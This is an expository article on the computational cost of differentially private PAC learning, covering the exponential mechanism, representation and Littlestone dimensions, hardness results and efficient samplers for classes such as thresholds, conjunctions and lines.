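# The running time of differentially private PAC learners: why the general methods are slow and which efficient ones exist

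## What does it mean to learn privately, and to do so efficiently?

In theoretical computer science, differentially private PAC learning is the study of how an algorithm can learn a classification rule from records about people while revealing very little about any one of them. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, describes what it takes to predict well from random examples. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined in 2006, limits how much one person's record may influence what an algorithm publishes. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 2008, combined the two. It illustrates the task with a medical dataset in which each record holds a patient's gender, age and blood pressure history, and a label for whether the patient has had a heart attack. The algorithm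 must learn to predict heart attacks in new patients without giving away any participant's record, including the label.

Their main finding was that private learning is nearly always possible with a modest number of examples if running time is unlimited. How much time it requires is a separate, harder question.

### Learning from random examples

Let every example x be a string of b bits. A concept class H is a set of functions that map each such string to 0 or 1, and one member of H, the target c, supplies the true labels. Examples arrive independently from a distribution D that the learner does not know. After seeing n labelled pairs (x, c(x)), the learner outputs a function h, its hypothesis, whose error is the chance of a wrong label on a fresh example:

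err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm is an (α, β)-PAC learner for H if, for every target in H and every distribution D,

Pr[err(h) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − β.

The probability here is over both the random sample and the algorithm's own coin flips. The requirement must hold for every distribution D, but it is attainable because the training and test examples come from the same D. Parts of the domain that rarely appear in training therefore contribute little to the test error.

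This is the realizable setting, in which some function in H labels every example correctly. In the agnostic setting the labels may be arbitrary, so the condition becomes err(h) ≤ OPT + α, where OPT is the smallest error of any function in H.

A learner is proper if its hypothesis always belongs to H, and improper if it may output any function. This distinction can determine whether a fast algorithm exists. Bun and Zhandry (2015), in *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning*, recall a classic example from non-private learning, the functions that are an OR of a fixed number of ANDs. An improper learner can learn them in polynomial time, but no proper learner can unless NP = RP, which few researchers expect.

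For a finite class there is a baseline that always works, which Joseph (2020), in *Differentially Private PAC Learning*, describes as going through all of H, counting each function's mistakes on the sample, and returning one with the fewest. A short calculation shows how many examples it needs in the realizable setting. A function with error above α agrees with the target on all n examples with probability at most (1 − α)^n, which is at most e^(−αn). There are at most |H| such bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−αn). This falls below β once

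n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / α.

The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. The number of steps grows with the size itself.

### The privacy requirement

Call two datasets S and S′ of n examples neighbours if they differ in exactly one example. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ.

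The guarantee is called pure privacy when δ = 0 and approximate privacy when δ > 0. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) takes ε = 0.1 as a typical value. Under pure privacy with this ε, replacing one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent.

The choice of δ needs more care, because the definition gives no meaningful protection if δ is too large. An algorithm that picks one record at random and publishes it in full satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, since changing a single record shifts the probability of any outcome by at most 1/n. Vadhan therefore requires δ to shrink faster than any inverse polynomial in n, and interprets it as a bound on the probability of a catastrophe, such as the release of the whole dataset.

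Differential privacy limits the effect of taking part in a study, but an observer can still learn things about people from the results. In Vadhan's example, a study finds that smoking is correlated with lung cancer, so anyone who knows that a given person smokes can infer that this person has a higher risk. They could have made the same inference if the smoker had stayed out of the study.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues stress that private learning combines an average-case requirement, accuracy, with a worst-case one, privacy. The accuracy guarantee has to hold only when the examples are random and, in the realizable setting, some member of H fits them. The privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones with contradictory labels that no target could produce. Many efficient learners rely on typical data being well behaved, but a proof of privacy cannot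 assume this.

Later proofs rely heavily on two consequences of the definition, post-processing and composition. Post-processing means that any computation on a private output stays private with the same ε and δ, provided it does not go back to the data. Composition means that if an algorithm queries the same data m times and each query is (ε, δ)-private, the whole algorithm is (mε, mδ)-private. For approximate privacy, a finer analysis shows that the first parameter grows only like ε·√(m·log(1/δ′)) if an extra δ′ is added to the second, because the evidence that separate outputs give about a record partly cancels. Under either bound, the guarantee weakens with each query, so a learner that takes many small steps needs more noise or more examples to maintain the same overall privacy.

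Group privacy extends the guarantee from one record to several. If S and S′ differ in r examples, one can walk from one to the other by changing a record at a time, applying the definition at each step, which gives

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^(rε) · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ·(e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For pure privacy, this bound is still meaningful at r = n, where it applies to any two datasets. An ε below 1/n is therefore useless, because the output would barely depend on the data. For approximate privacy, the additive term grows with r, and the bound gives no guarantee once r reaches about ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 138 records when ε = 0.1 and δ is one in a million. Vadhan attributes much of the extra power of approximate privacy to this difference.

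Some authors define neighbours by adding or deleting a record instead of replacing one. Moran and Yan (2026) use this definition in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*. They note that a replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so switching definitions changes their sample bounds only by constant factors.

### Thresholds, and a learner that gives a record away

Thresholds are the simplest class that illustrates all of this. The domain is the set of points 1, 2, …, N, and the class consists of the N + 1 functions h_0, h_1, …, h_N, where h_t labels x with 1 if x ≤ t and with 0 otherwise.

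The VC dimension of H, written v and named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. It is a better measure of how hard thresholds are to learn than the number of functions in the class, which overstates the difficulty. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but given two points x < y, no threshold labels x with 0 and y with 1. So v = 1, however long the line. Without privacy, the VC dimension governs the number of examples needed for any class, finite or infinite. In the realizable setting, on the order of (v·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α examples are enough.

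For thresholds an even simpler argument works. The learner finds the largest example with label 1, call it m, and outputs h_m (or h_0 if it saw no positive example). Since m never exceeds the true cut-off t, the hypothesis errs only on points between m and t. Let s be the largest point for which the interval from s to t has probability at least α. If at least one training example lands in that interval, then m ≥ s, and the region of error has probability below α. All n examples miss the interval with probability at most (1 − α)^n, which is at most β once n ≥ ln(1/β)/α. (If no such s exists, the positive points together have probability less than α, so the error is below α whatever examples the learner sees.) For 5 per cent error and a 5 per cent chance of failure, 60 examples are enough, whether N is a hundred or 2^64. Bun and Zhandry give this argument for an encrypted version of the class,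 and it applies here unchanged.

The same rule can reveal a person's data. If the points are salaries, the published cut-off is somebody's exact salary. The rule also fails the formal definition of privacy. Suppose a dataset's largest positive example m occurs once, and we replace that record with a smaller positive one. The learner outputs h_m with probability 1 on the first dataset and probability 0 on the second, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies.

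A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two kinds of points by a plane, has the same problem, because a small number of data points determine where it places the plane. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use it to show that an output much shorter than the data may still contain some of the data unaltered. Adding a fixed amount of noise does not fix the threshold rule, because D may put all its weight on a tiny interval around t, where a small shift ruins the accuracy. Private learners for thresholds exist, but all of them need a number of examples that grows with N, though extremely slowly.

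### A second dimension, from learning online

VC dimension therefore cannot determine which classes are privately learnable. The measure that does is the Littlestone dimension, which comes from online learning, a model that involves no privacy and assumes no probability distribution.

In online learning, as Littlestone formulated it in the 1980s, an adversary presents points one at a time. The learner predicts each point's label and then sees the correct label. The correct labels must all agree with a single member of H. The learner has mistake bound M if it never errs more than M times, whatever the adversary does. The Littlestone dimension of H, written L, is the smallest mistake bound any learner can achieve.

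For thresholds, the right strategy is binary search. The learner keeps the range of cut-offs that are still possible and predicts according to the middle one, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the range. With N = 7 there are eight possible cut-offs, and after three mistakes only one remains. The adversary can force three mistakes by asking about point 4, then about 2 or 6, then about an odd-numbered point, and declaring each prediction wrong. In general, L is log₂(N + 1), rounded down. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) gives this value along with v = 1.

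L can also be defined by drawing the adversary's plan as a complete binary tree. Each internal node holds a point, and the two branches below it stand for the labels 0 and 1. H shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some function in H gives the points on the path the labels of the branches taken. L is the depth of the deepest tree that H shatters. If H can label a set of v points in every way, then placing the i-th point at every node of level i gives a shattered tree of depth v, so v ≤ L. A shattered tree of depth L has 2^L leaves, and each needs a different function in H, so L ≤ log₂|H|. For thresholds on a line of 2^64 − 1 points, v is only 1, while L is 64, which equals log₂|H|.

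A class is learnable under approximate privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite. Moran and Yan start from this equivalence. For example, thresholds on an infinite line can be learned from sixty examples without privacy, but no number of examples is enough to learn them under approximate privacy.

Binary search is a special case of a general strategy called halving, in which the learner keeps every function in H that fits the answers so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining functions, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes on any finite class. Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, point out that halving runs fast only for certain structured classes. For thresholds, the remaining functions form an interval, so the learner needs to store only its two endpoints. Without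 such structure, the learner has to evaluate the remaining functions one by one.

### What counts as efficient

On a line of N = 2^b points, b bits describe an example and about b bits describe a threshold, but there are more than 2^b thresholds. The classes that researchers want to learn usually have this property: each function has a short description, but there are exponentially many functions. An efficient learner is therefore one whose running time is polynomial in b, not in the number of functions or points. When b = 64, about log₂|H| examples means about 64, times factors for accuracy and privacy, but trying every function in H at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

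Polynomial growth makes sense only for a family of classes, one for each b. Definitions differ slightly in what else the polynomial may contain. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues allow b, 1/α, 1/ε and log(1/β). Bun and Zhandry add the length of the target's description, which matters for classes that contain functions with both short and long descriptions. Their definition also allows 1/β, although the running time of their learner for encrypted thresholds depends on β only through log(1/β). Efficient usually means running in time polynomial in b, the length of the target's description, 1/α, 1/ε and log(1/β), and this definition fits nearly all of the results.

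Sample complexity, the running time of a known algorithm, and a lower bound on running time are easy to confuse. The sample complexity of a class is the smallest number of examples with which some private learner succeeds, however slow it is. The running time of a known algorithm describes only that algorithm, and a faster one may exist. A lower bound on running time applies to every possible algorithm. If the best known learner for a class takes exponential time, that is not by itself evidence that every learner must. For example, without privacy, a threshold can be learned by trying all of H, which takes 2^b steps, or by finding the largest positive example, which takes one pass over the data.

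An efficient learner uses at most polynomially many examples, because it has to read them. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that about log|H| examples, up to factors in the accuracy and privacy parameters, always suffice for pure privacy, using the exponential mechanism, a private selection rule that favours candidates with few mistakes. If the hypotheses of some non-private learner for a class fit into polynomially many bits, there are at most 2^poly(b) of them, and the logarithm of that number is polynomial. Private learning of such a class therefore never needs more than polynomially many examples, so a proof that it needs more than polynomial time can't rely on sample size. So far, such proofs have relied on cryptography.

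A learner can test a single hypothesis quickly and privately by computing the fraction of the data that it labels correctly and adding random noise of size about 1/(εn). Kasiviswanathan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to searching an exponentially large space for a good hypothesis.

### The question, in 2008 and since

With sample size settled to within a polynomial, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues asked whether every class with an efficient learner also has an efficient private one. Earlier work had shown how to make a learner private if it uses only approximate averages over the data, and they found an efficient private learner for parities, the functions that report whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Together, these results covered essentially every class they knew to be efficiently learnable for arbitrary distributions, which gave them some reason to expect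 that the answer might be yes. They called the search for a class that can be learned efficiently, but not both privately and efficiently, "an interesting and important question".

Bun and Zhandry found such a class seven years later, under strong cryptographic assumptions. If those assumptions hold, their example settles the universal version of the question, but we can infer little from it about the classes that people actually use. Bun, Cohen and Desai therefore ask for a classification of when private learners with small samples exist and when they can be made to run fast.

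Progress on how many examples private learning needs does not necessarily lead to faster algorithms. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Invited Open Problem*, observe that H is finite in any realistic model of computation, so log|H| examples are always enough. They ask whether the true number can be brought down close to the VC dimension, which is a question only about sample size. Moran and Yan have since proved that, for fixed accuracy and privacy parameters, on the order of L·log L examples suffice for every class with finite L. This is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible bound that depends on L alone. They state the result "without asserting computational efficiency".

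## Why does the general learner under pure privacy take exponential time?

The bound of about log|H| examples comes from a single algorithm, which Kasiviswanathan and colleagues adapted from auction design. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) considered a seller with an unlimited supply of a product who wants to charge everyone the single price that earns the most, without revealing anyone's bid. As with thresholds, adding noise to the best answer does not work, because if every buyer will pay at most 10 euros, a price of 10.01 sells nothing. Their exponential mechanism instead draws the answer at random from a list of candidates, with good candidates far more likely to be chosen than bad ones.

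### Drawing a hypothesis by its score

The mechanism needs a score q(S, h) that measures how well candidate h suits dataset S. Let Δ be the sensitivity of the score, meaning the most that replacing one record can change the score of any candidate. The mechanism outputs h with probability

Pr[h] = exp(ε·q(S, h)/2Δ) / Σ_g exp(ε·q(S, g)/2Δ),

where the sum runs over all candidates g. In the learner of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues the candidates are the functions in H, and the score is minus the number of training examples that h mislabels. One example can change that number by at most 1, so Δ = 1, and each additional mistake multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by e^(−ε/2). With ε = 1, a function that makes 20 more mistakes than another is about 22,000 times less likely. Moran and Yan describe the mechanism as the private counterpart of empirical risk minimisation, the non-private rule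 that returns a function with the fewest training mistakes.

To prove privacy, suppose one example is replaced. The numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each term of the sum in the denominator changes by at most the same factor, so the whole sum does too. The probability of any one output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, and adding over the outputs in a set T gives the definition of pure privacy. This proof holds wherever the data came from and whether or not any function in H fits them.

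### Where the logarithm comes from

Let ê be the lowest training error of any function in H. A function with training error above ê + γ makes more than γn mistakes beyond those of the best function, so its probability is below e^(−εγn/2). At most |H| functions are that bad, which gives

Pr[training error > ê + γ] ≤ |H|·e^(−εγn/2).

The right-hand side falls to β once

n ≥ 2·(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / (εγ).

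Each bad candidate becomes exponentially less likely to be chosen as the sample grows, so a sample proportional to the logarithm of the number of bad candidates is enough to make choosing any of them unlikely. The same reasoning applies to the non-private baseline, which is why Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call their result a private version of Occam's razor.

A low training error still has to imply a low error on fresh examples, and this step differs between the two settings. In the realizable setting the target belongs to H, so ê = 0. It is enough to ask for a training error of at most α/2 and to rule out functions whose true error exceeds α but whose training error is at most α/2. A standard concentration inequality, the Chernoff bound, shows that any one such function looks that good with probability at most e^(−αn/8). Allowing each of the two steps to fail with probability β/2 gives

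n ≥ max{4/(εα), 8/α} · ln(2|H|/β).

Nikolov derives the first term with the same constant in the lecture slides *CSC2412*. For ε below 1/2, this term is the larger one, so the sample size is of order log|H|/(εα), which exceeds the non-private baseline by a factor of order 1/ε.

In the agnostic setting ê may be far from zero, and the learner has to tell an error of, say, 30 per cent from one of 35 per cent. An average over n examples fluctuates by about 1/√n, so this takes on the order of 1/α² examples even without privacy. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues obtain a sample of order

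(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²}.

When ε is at least α, the second term dominates and the bound is within a constant factor of the non-private one, because agnostic learning needs so many examples even without privacy.

The bound extends to infinite classes if the domain is finite. Sauer's lemma implies that a class of VC dimension v on the 2^b strings of b bits contains at most about 2^(bv) different functions. The generic learner therefore needs on the order of v·b examples, with the same dependence on the other parameters.

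### A hundred variables

A conjunction is an AND of conditions such as "x₁ is true and x₇ is false". Over k variables there are 3^k conjunctions, since each variable may appear plain, appear negated or be absent. For k = 100 this is about 5 × 10^47 candidates, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 110. With ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the tail bound gives

n ≥ 2·(110 + 3)/0.05 ≈ 4,500

examples for a training error of at most 5 per cent. For a true error of at most 10 per cent, the realizable bound asks for about 9,100 examples, or about 45,400 if ε = 0.1. The non-private baseline needs about 1,130. These constants come from simple inequalities and are probably loose, but none of the sample sizes would trouble a medium-sized hospital.

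Sampling directly from the definition means computing a weight for every candidate, because the denominator is a sum over all of them. *Fast-MWEM* (2026), a paper on private data release, therefore gives the mechanism's running time as linear in the number of candidates. At a billion conjunctions per second, the sum would take about 10^31 years, even though the dataset fits into 60 kilobytes and the answer into 159 bits. With 200 variables, the sample needed for 5 per cent training error would rise to about 8,900, while the number of candidates would be squared.

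Without privacy, a learner can solve the same problem in a single pass over the data. It starts with the conjunction of all 200 possible conditions and removes each one that some positive example violates. One unusual patient can make the learner remove a condition that everybody else satisfies, so this rule exposes individuals just as the largest-positive-example rule does for thresholds.

### A shorter list of candidates

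One way to save time is to choose from fewer candidates. An improper learner can use any list of candidates that contains a good approximation to every target under every distribution. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*, shrink the list as far as possible by making it random.

The main example is the class of point functions, each of which labels exactly one of the 2^b strings with 1. A fixed list needs at least b functions, and on the order of b/α² are enough. A random list can be much shorter. Suppose each function on it labels every string with 1 independently with probability α/2, and let j be the string that the target labels with 1. A random function labels j correctly with probability α/2. Its expected error on the other strings is at most α/2, so with probability at least 1/2 its error there is at most α. It is therefore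 a good hypothesis with probability at least α/4. A list of (4/α)·ln(1/β) such functions then contains a good one with probability at least 1 − β. The length of this list does not depend on b, and for α = β = 0.05 it is 240 functions.

A truly random function on 2^b strings would take 2^b bits to write down. But the calculation compares j with only one other string at a time, so the labels need only be pairwise independent. Functions with this weaker property have short descriptions and are quick to evaluate. Beimel and colleagues use them to build a polynomial-time private learner for point functions whose sample size does not grow with b. An earlier efficient learner also had a sample size that did not grow with b, but it relied on a cryptographic assumption.

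A proper learner cannot use the short list. If D puts all its weight on j, the only accurate point function is the one for j, so a learner that succeeds half the time must output it at least that often. By group privacy, the learner must then output it with probability at least e^(−εn)/2 on any other dataset, including a fixed one chosen independently of j. On that fixed dataset, the probabilities for all 2^b choices of j add up to at most 1, so n ≥ (b − 1)·ln 2/ε. *Differentially Private PAC Learning* sketches this technique, called a packing argument, and notes that without privacy, proper and improper learners need nearly the same number of examples.

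A random list of functions represents H if, for every target in H and every distribution D, it has probability at least 3/4 of containing a function with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension of H, written RepDim, is the smallest d for which some random list of at most e^d functions represents H. To learn H, the algorithm draws a list without looking at the data and runs the exponential mechanism on it. Taking majority votes over functions from several lists reduces the error from 1/4 to α and multiplies the dimension by about ln(1/α). The resulting sample size is of order RepDim/(εα), up to logarithmic factors in 1/α and 1/β.

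No purely private learner can do substantially better. Suppose a learner with n examples outputs a function of error at most 1/4 at least half the time. For any target and distribution, there must be some dataset on which it does so with probability at least 1/2. Now run the learner on a dummy dataset of n zeros. The two datasets differ in at most n records, so group privacy guarantees a good output with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. About 2.8·e^(εn) runs on the dummy data therefore produce a list that contains a good function with probability at least 3/4. The dummy data do not depend on the target or on D, so this one random list serves the whole class. It follows that RepDim ≤ εn + 1.02, or

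n ≥ (RepDim − 1.02)/ε.

Beimel and colleagues tighten the bound to order RepDim/(εα) by considering distributions that put almost all their weight on one fixed string. A typical dataset then differs from a suitable dummy dataset in only about 8αn records, so group privacy gives a stronger guarantee.

The list method uses nearly the fewest examples possible, but its running time grows with the length of the list, which can be e^RepDim. The number of examples n must be at least of order RepDim/(εα), so direct selection is fast only when very few examples are enough. The list has polynomial length if RepDim grows like log b, but exponential length if RepDim grows like b.

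Another obstacle is that the theorem does not provide a way to construct the list. The definition requires only that a suitable random list exists, and the lower-bound proof produces one by running an arbitrary learner exponentially many times. That learner may itself be extremely slow, and it need not even be an algorithm, as Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out for their own generic learner. For example, if the members of H correspond to the computer programs that eventually halt, no procedure can decide which functions belong to H, yet the probabilities in the exponential mechanism are still well defined. These problems affect the running time but not the dimension, which describes only sample size.

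### Short lists as short messages

The representation dimension is hard to compute from its definition. Feldman and Xiao (2014), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, showed that it equals, up to constant factors, the number of bits needed to solve a communication problem that researchers had long studied for other reasons. In this problem, Alice knows a function f in H, Bob knows a point x, and both see the same random coins. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he must work out f(x) with probability at least 2/3.

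To turn a random list into a protocol, Alice and Bob use the shared coins to draw the same list, and Alice sends the position of a function that approximates f. Conversely, once the coins are fixed, each possible message determines a function that maps every x to Bob's answer. A protocol with c-bit messages therefore gives a random list of at most 2^c functions.

This view gives a lower bound in terms of the Littlestone dimension L. H shatters a tree of depth L. Alice holds L secret bits, which describe a path from the root to a leaf, and some function f in H labels the points on the path with those bits. If Bob knows the first i − 1 bits, he knows which node the path has reached, and the next bit is the value of f at that node's point. A protocol for evaluating f would therefore let him recover bit i, whichever i he chose. Since Alice does not know i, she must send at least a constant fraction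 of L bits. Hence RepDim is at least of order L, and so is the number of examples a purely private learner needs.

This gives order b for thresholds on 2^b points. For halfspaces on a grid with N points along each of k axes, L is at least k(k − 1)/2 · log₂N, while the VC dimension is k + 1.

The representation dimension can also be far larger than L. Feldman and Xiao use lines in a p-by-p plane, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. Each function labels (x, y) with 1 exactly when y = ax + c for some a and c. An online learner can predict 0 until its mistakes have revealed two points, which determine the line, so L = 2. In the communication problem, Alice has one of p² possible lines. If her message is much shorter than log₂p bits, more than p lines typically remain possible. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random point on one of the remaining lines looks to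 Bob almost like a uniformly random point in the plane. Feldman and Xiao use this to prove that the message needs at least log₂p − 7 bits for an error probability of 1/5.

| Class | Number of functions | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Representation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions on b bits | 2^b | 1 | 1 | constant |
| Thresholds on 2^b points | 2^b + 1 | 1 | b | order b |
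| Lines in a p-by-p plane | p² | 2 | 2 | order log p |
| Conjunctions over k variables | 3^k | k | between k and 1.6k | order k |

The class of lines also separates pure from approximate privacy. Feldman and Xiao give a learner with approximate privacy whose sample size depends only on log(1/δ), log(1/β) and 1/(εα), not on p. Dharangutte and Sanyal recall that the representation dimension still gives a lower bound under approximate privacy, but the bound stops growing at about log(ε/δ).

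As the last row of the table shows, every candidate list for conjunctions is exponentially long in k, even if it contains improper hypotheses, so direct selection is slow no matter how the candidates are chosen.

### Is the mechanism slow, or the problem?

For some classes, there is strong evidence that no program can draw from the same distribution without visiting every candidate, because a program that did so would also solve a problem that is hard even without privacy.

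A program that could sample from the exponential mechanism for H in polynomial time on every dataset could also be used to find, with high probability, the function in H that makes the fewest mistakes on any m labelled examples, even contradictory ones. To do this, we copy each example r times and run the program on the copies with ε = 1. A function that is not optimal makes at least one more mistake than the best one on the original data, so it makes at least r more on the copies, and the program outputs it with probability at most e^(−r/2). The chance of drawing any non-optimal function is therefore at most |H|·e^(−r/2), so r = 2·ln(|H|/β) copies are enough to make the output an exact minimiser with probability at least 1 − β. For conjunctions over 100 variables and β = 0.05, that is 226 copies of each example. Any other fast method that chooses a function from H, private or not, would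 also find an exact minimiser if its training error came within less than 1/m of the best.

For several basic classes this minimisation is NP-hard. Early results for conjunctions ruled out only exact solutions, and later ones ruled out guaranteeing more than 767/770 and then 58/59 of the best possible agreement. Feldman and various co-authors then showed that even if some conjunction labels 99 per cent of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that labels 51 per cent correctly. That threshold is nearly as low as possible, because one of the two constant functions always labels at least half the examples correctly. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proved that the task stays NP-hard even if the learner may output any halfspace. So unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can sample from the exponential mechanism over conjunctions,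 or over halfspaces in high dimension, on all datasets.

This explains why the mechanism is slow, but it is little evidence that privacy is the cause. Feldman and colleagues treat proper agnostic learning as equivalent to this minimisation, so a non-private agnostic learner that must output a conjunction faces the same obstacle. They also note that an efficient improper learner, which may output other kinds of hypothesis, would yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs), a major open problem when they wrote.

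In realizable learning, where some hypothesis in the class fits all the examples, a learner can find a consistent conjunction quickly by striking out violated conditions, and halfspaces are also efficiently learnable. The exponential mechanism is no faster in this case, because its accuracy guarantee covers every dataset, including the contradictory ones on which the problem is NP-hard. A private PAC learner must be private on those datasets but need not be accurate. Conjunctions have a polynomial-time private learner that uses only approximate averages, and parities have one that uses linear algebra, even though every list of hypotheses for parities is exponentially long. For these classes, the exponential time comes from the general method, which solves a harder problem than private PAC learning requires.

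### When the same distribution is easy to sample

In other cases the exponential mechanism itself runs fast. The simplest case is a class, such as point functions, that has a short list of hypotheses that can be drawn and evaluated quickly.

The learner can also sample quickly from a long list of hypotheses if they fall into a few groups whose members have equal scores. For example, n examples divide a line of N points into at most n + 1 stretches, and all thresholds within a stretch label the data identically. The learner can multiply the number of thresholds in each stretch by their common weight, draw a stretch with probability proportional to the result, and then pick a threshold uniformly within it. The output has exactly the distribution of the exponential mechanism over all N + 1 thresholds. For N = 2^64 and 5,000 examples, the learner computes about 5,000 weights instead of 1.8 ×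 10^19.

Lines in the p-by-p plane allow a similar calculation. The number of mistakes a line makes depends only on which training points it passes through. At most n(n − 1)/2 lines pass through two or more training points, and the program can list them. Exactly p lines pass through each point, so subtraction gives the number of lines that pass through that training point and no other, and then the number that pass through none. The computation takes time polynomial in n and log p, although there are p² candidates and the length of every usable list grows as a power of p.

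By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label n examples in at most (en/v)^v different ways. For fixed v, the number of groups of hypotheses that label the examples identically is therefore polynomial in n. Sampling is fast whenever one can list these groups and count their members. Conjunctions over 100 variables have v = 100, and with 4,500 examples the bound on the number of groups exceeds 3^100, the number of conjunctions.

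A different method applies when the candidates are vectors in a convex region of k-dimensional space and the score is concave. The mechanism's density is then log-concave, so it has no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* uses this property to give a polynomial-time sampler for convex losses.

 

The random walk only approximates the desired density, so *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) divides the privacy parameter ε into three equal parts. The desired density is itself private with parameter ε/3. The walk's error may multiply or divide any probability by at most e^(ε/3) on each of two neighbouring datasets, which accounts for the other two parts.

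Pure privacy makes this approximation unusually hard. Most analyses of random walks bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Even when this distance is small, an event can have probability zero on one dataset and a tiny positive probability on its neighbour, which pure privacy forbids. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees* (2021) therefore bounds the largest ratio of probabilities. Known running times for total variation grew only logarithmically with the required precision, while earlier samplers with ratio guarantees had running times that grew polynomially with the precision and as a large power of the dimension.

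Later work reduced these overheads. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions over Polytopes via a Soft-Threshold Dikin Walk* (2022) gives a faster sampler that still attains the lowest expected loss possible under pure privacy, up to constant factors. If the score is also smooth and strongly concave (it curves downwards at no less than a fixed rate), *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) shows how to draw samples with no approximation error.

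A designer can sometimes replace a non-concave score with a concave one. *Efficient Mean Estimation with Pure Differential Privacy via a Sum-of-Squares Exponential Mechanism* (2021) does this for estimating an average in many dimensions, using a score that is the solution of a convex optimisation problem.

The number of training mistakes is not a concave score, because it stays constant as a halfspace's boundary moves and then jumps up or down when the boundary crosses an example. A learner can sample efficiently by using a convex loss instead, but the halfspace that minimizes this loss may make many more mistakes than the best one.

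## What makes the general learners under approximate privacy slow?

Under pure privacy, the number of examples a learner needs depends on the representation dimension, which can be far larger than the Littlestone dimension L. Under approximate privacy, every class with finite L can be learned from a number of examples that depends only on L and the accuracy and privacy parameters. Since 2020, four papers have reduced that number from doubly exponential in L to nearly linear. Their learners are all still slow, because they compute the Littlestone dimensions of many subclasses and draw from very long lists of candidates.

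### Bounds in the Littlestone dimension

Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the first general bound, which is doubly exponential in L. (An earlier version of their paper claimed a singly exponential bound, and some later papers still quote it, but the argument contained an error.) Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy*, reduced the number to about L⁶, and Lyu (2025), in *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited*, to about L⁵. The L·log L bound of Moran and Yan reads in full

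n = O( (L·log(L/(αεδ)) + log(1/β)) / (αε) ).

For L = 20, ignoring constants and smaller factors, L⁶ is 64 million, L⁵ is 3.2 million and L·ln L is about 60. The doubly exponential 2^(2^L) has more than 315,000 digits.

These bounds improve on the log|H| examples that the ordinary exponential mechanism needs only if L is well below log|H|. For thresholds on a line of 2^64 points, L and log₂|H| are both about 64, so the bounds give no improvement. The improvement is large for linear subspaces. For vectors with 1,000 coordinates over the field with two elements, the class of all subspaces of dimension at most 20 has L = 20, while log₂|H| is about 19,600.

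The best general lower bound on the number of examples is of order v + log* L. The v term is needed even without privacy. The iterated logarithm log* L is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of L before the value drops to 1 or below. It is 4 for L = 64 and at most 5 for any L up to 2^65,536. Dharangutte and Sanyal recall that this term comes from threshold functions. Every class of Littlestone dimension L contains a copy of the thresholds on about log L points, and learning thresholds on N points under approximate privacy takes on the order of log* N examples.

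The upper and lower bounds are therefore far apart, and each is nearly tight for some classes. Thresholds on 2^L points need only about (log* L)^1.5 examples, by a result that Ghazi and colleagues cite, so a bound that grows like L is far too high for them. The class of all functions on L points has v = L and needs on the order of L examples even without privacy, so a general upper bound that depends only on L must be at least linear in L.

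No one yet knows whether a number of examples polynomial in v and log* L is enough for every class. Bun and colleagues asked this in 2021, and Nissim and colleagues raised it again in 2026. If it is enough, privacy hardly affects the sample size in practice, since log* L is at most 5 for any class one could write down. Dharangutte and Sanyal have since shown that v and L do not determine the exact number. They construct pairs of classes with the same v and L, where one class needs about v·log*(L/v) examples and the other about v + log* L, up to logarithmic factors. Both numbers are polynomial in v and log* L, so this result does not settle the question.

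### Predicting by dimension

The learners build on the Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA), Littlestone's online learner with the smallest possible mistake bound. Like halving, it keeps the version space, the set of functions in H that fit all the labels so far. Given a new point x, it splits the version space into the functions that label x with 0 and those that label x with 1. It computes the Littlestone dimension of each part and predicts the label of the part with the larger dimension.

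Suppose the version space has dimension L. The two parts cannot both have dimension L, because placing x above a shattered tree of depth L for each part would give a shattered tree of depth L + 1. So when the SOA makes a mistake, the remaining part has dimension at most L − 1. After L mistakes the dimension is 0, so only the target function remains.

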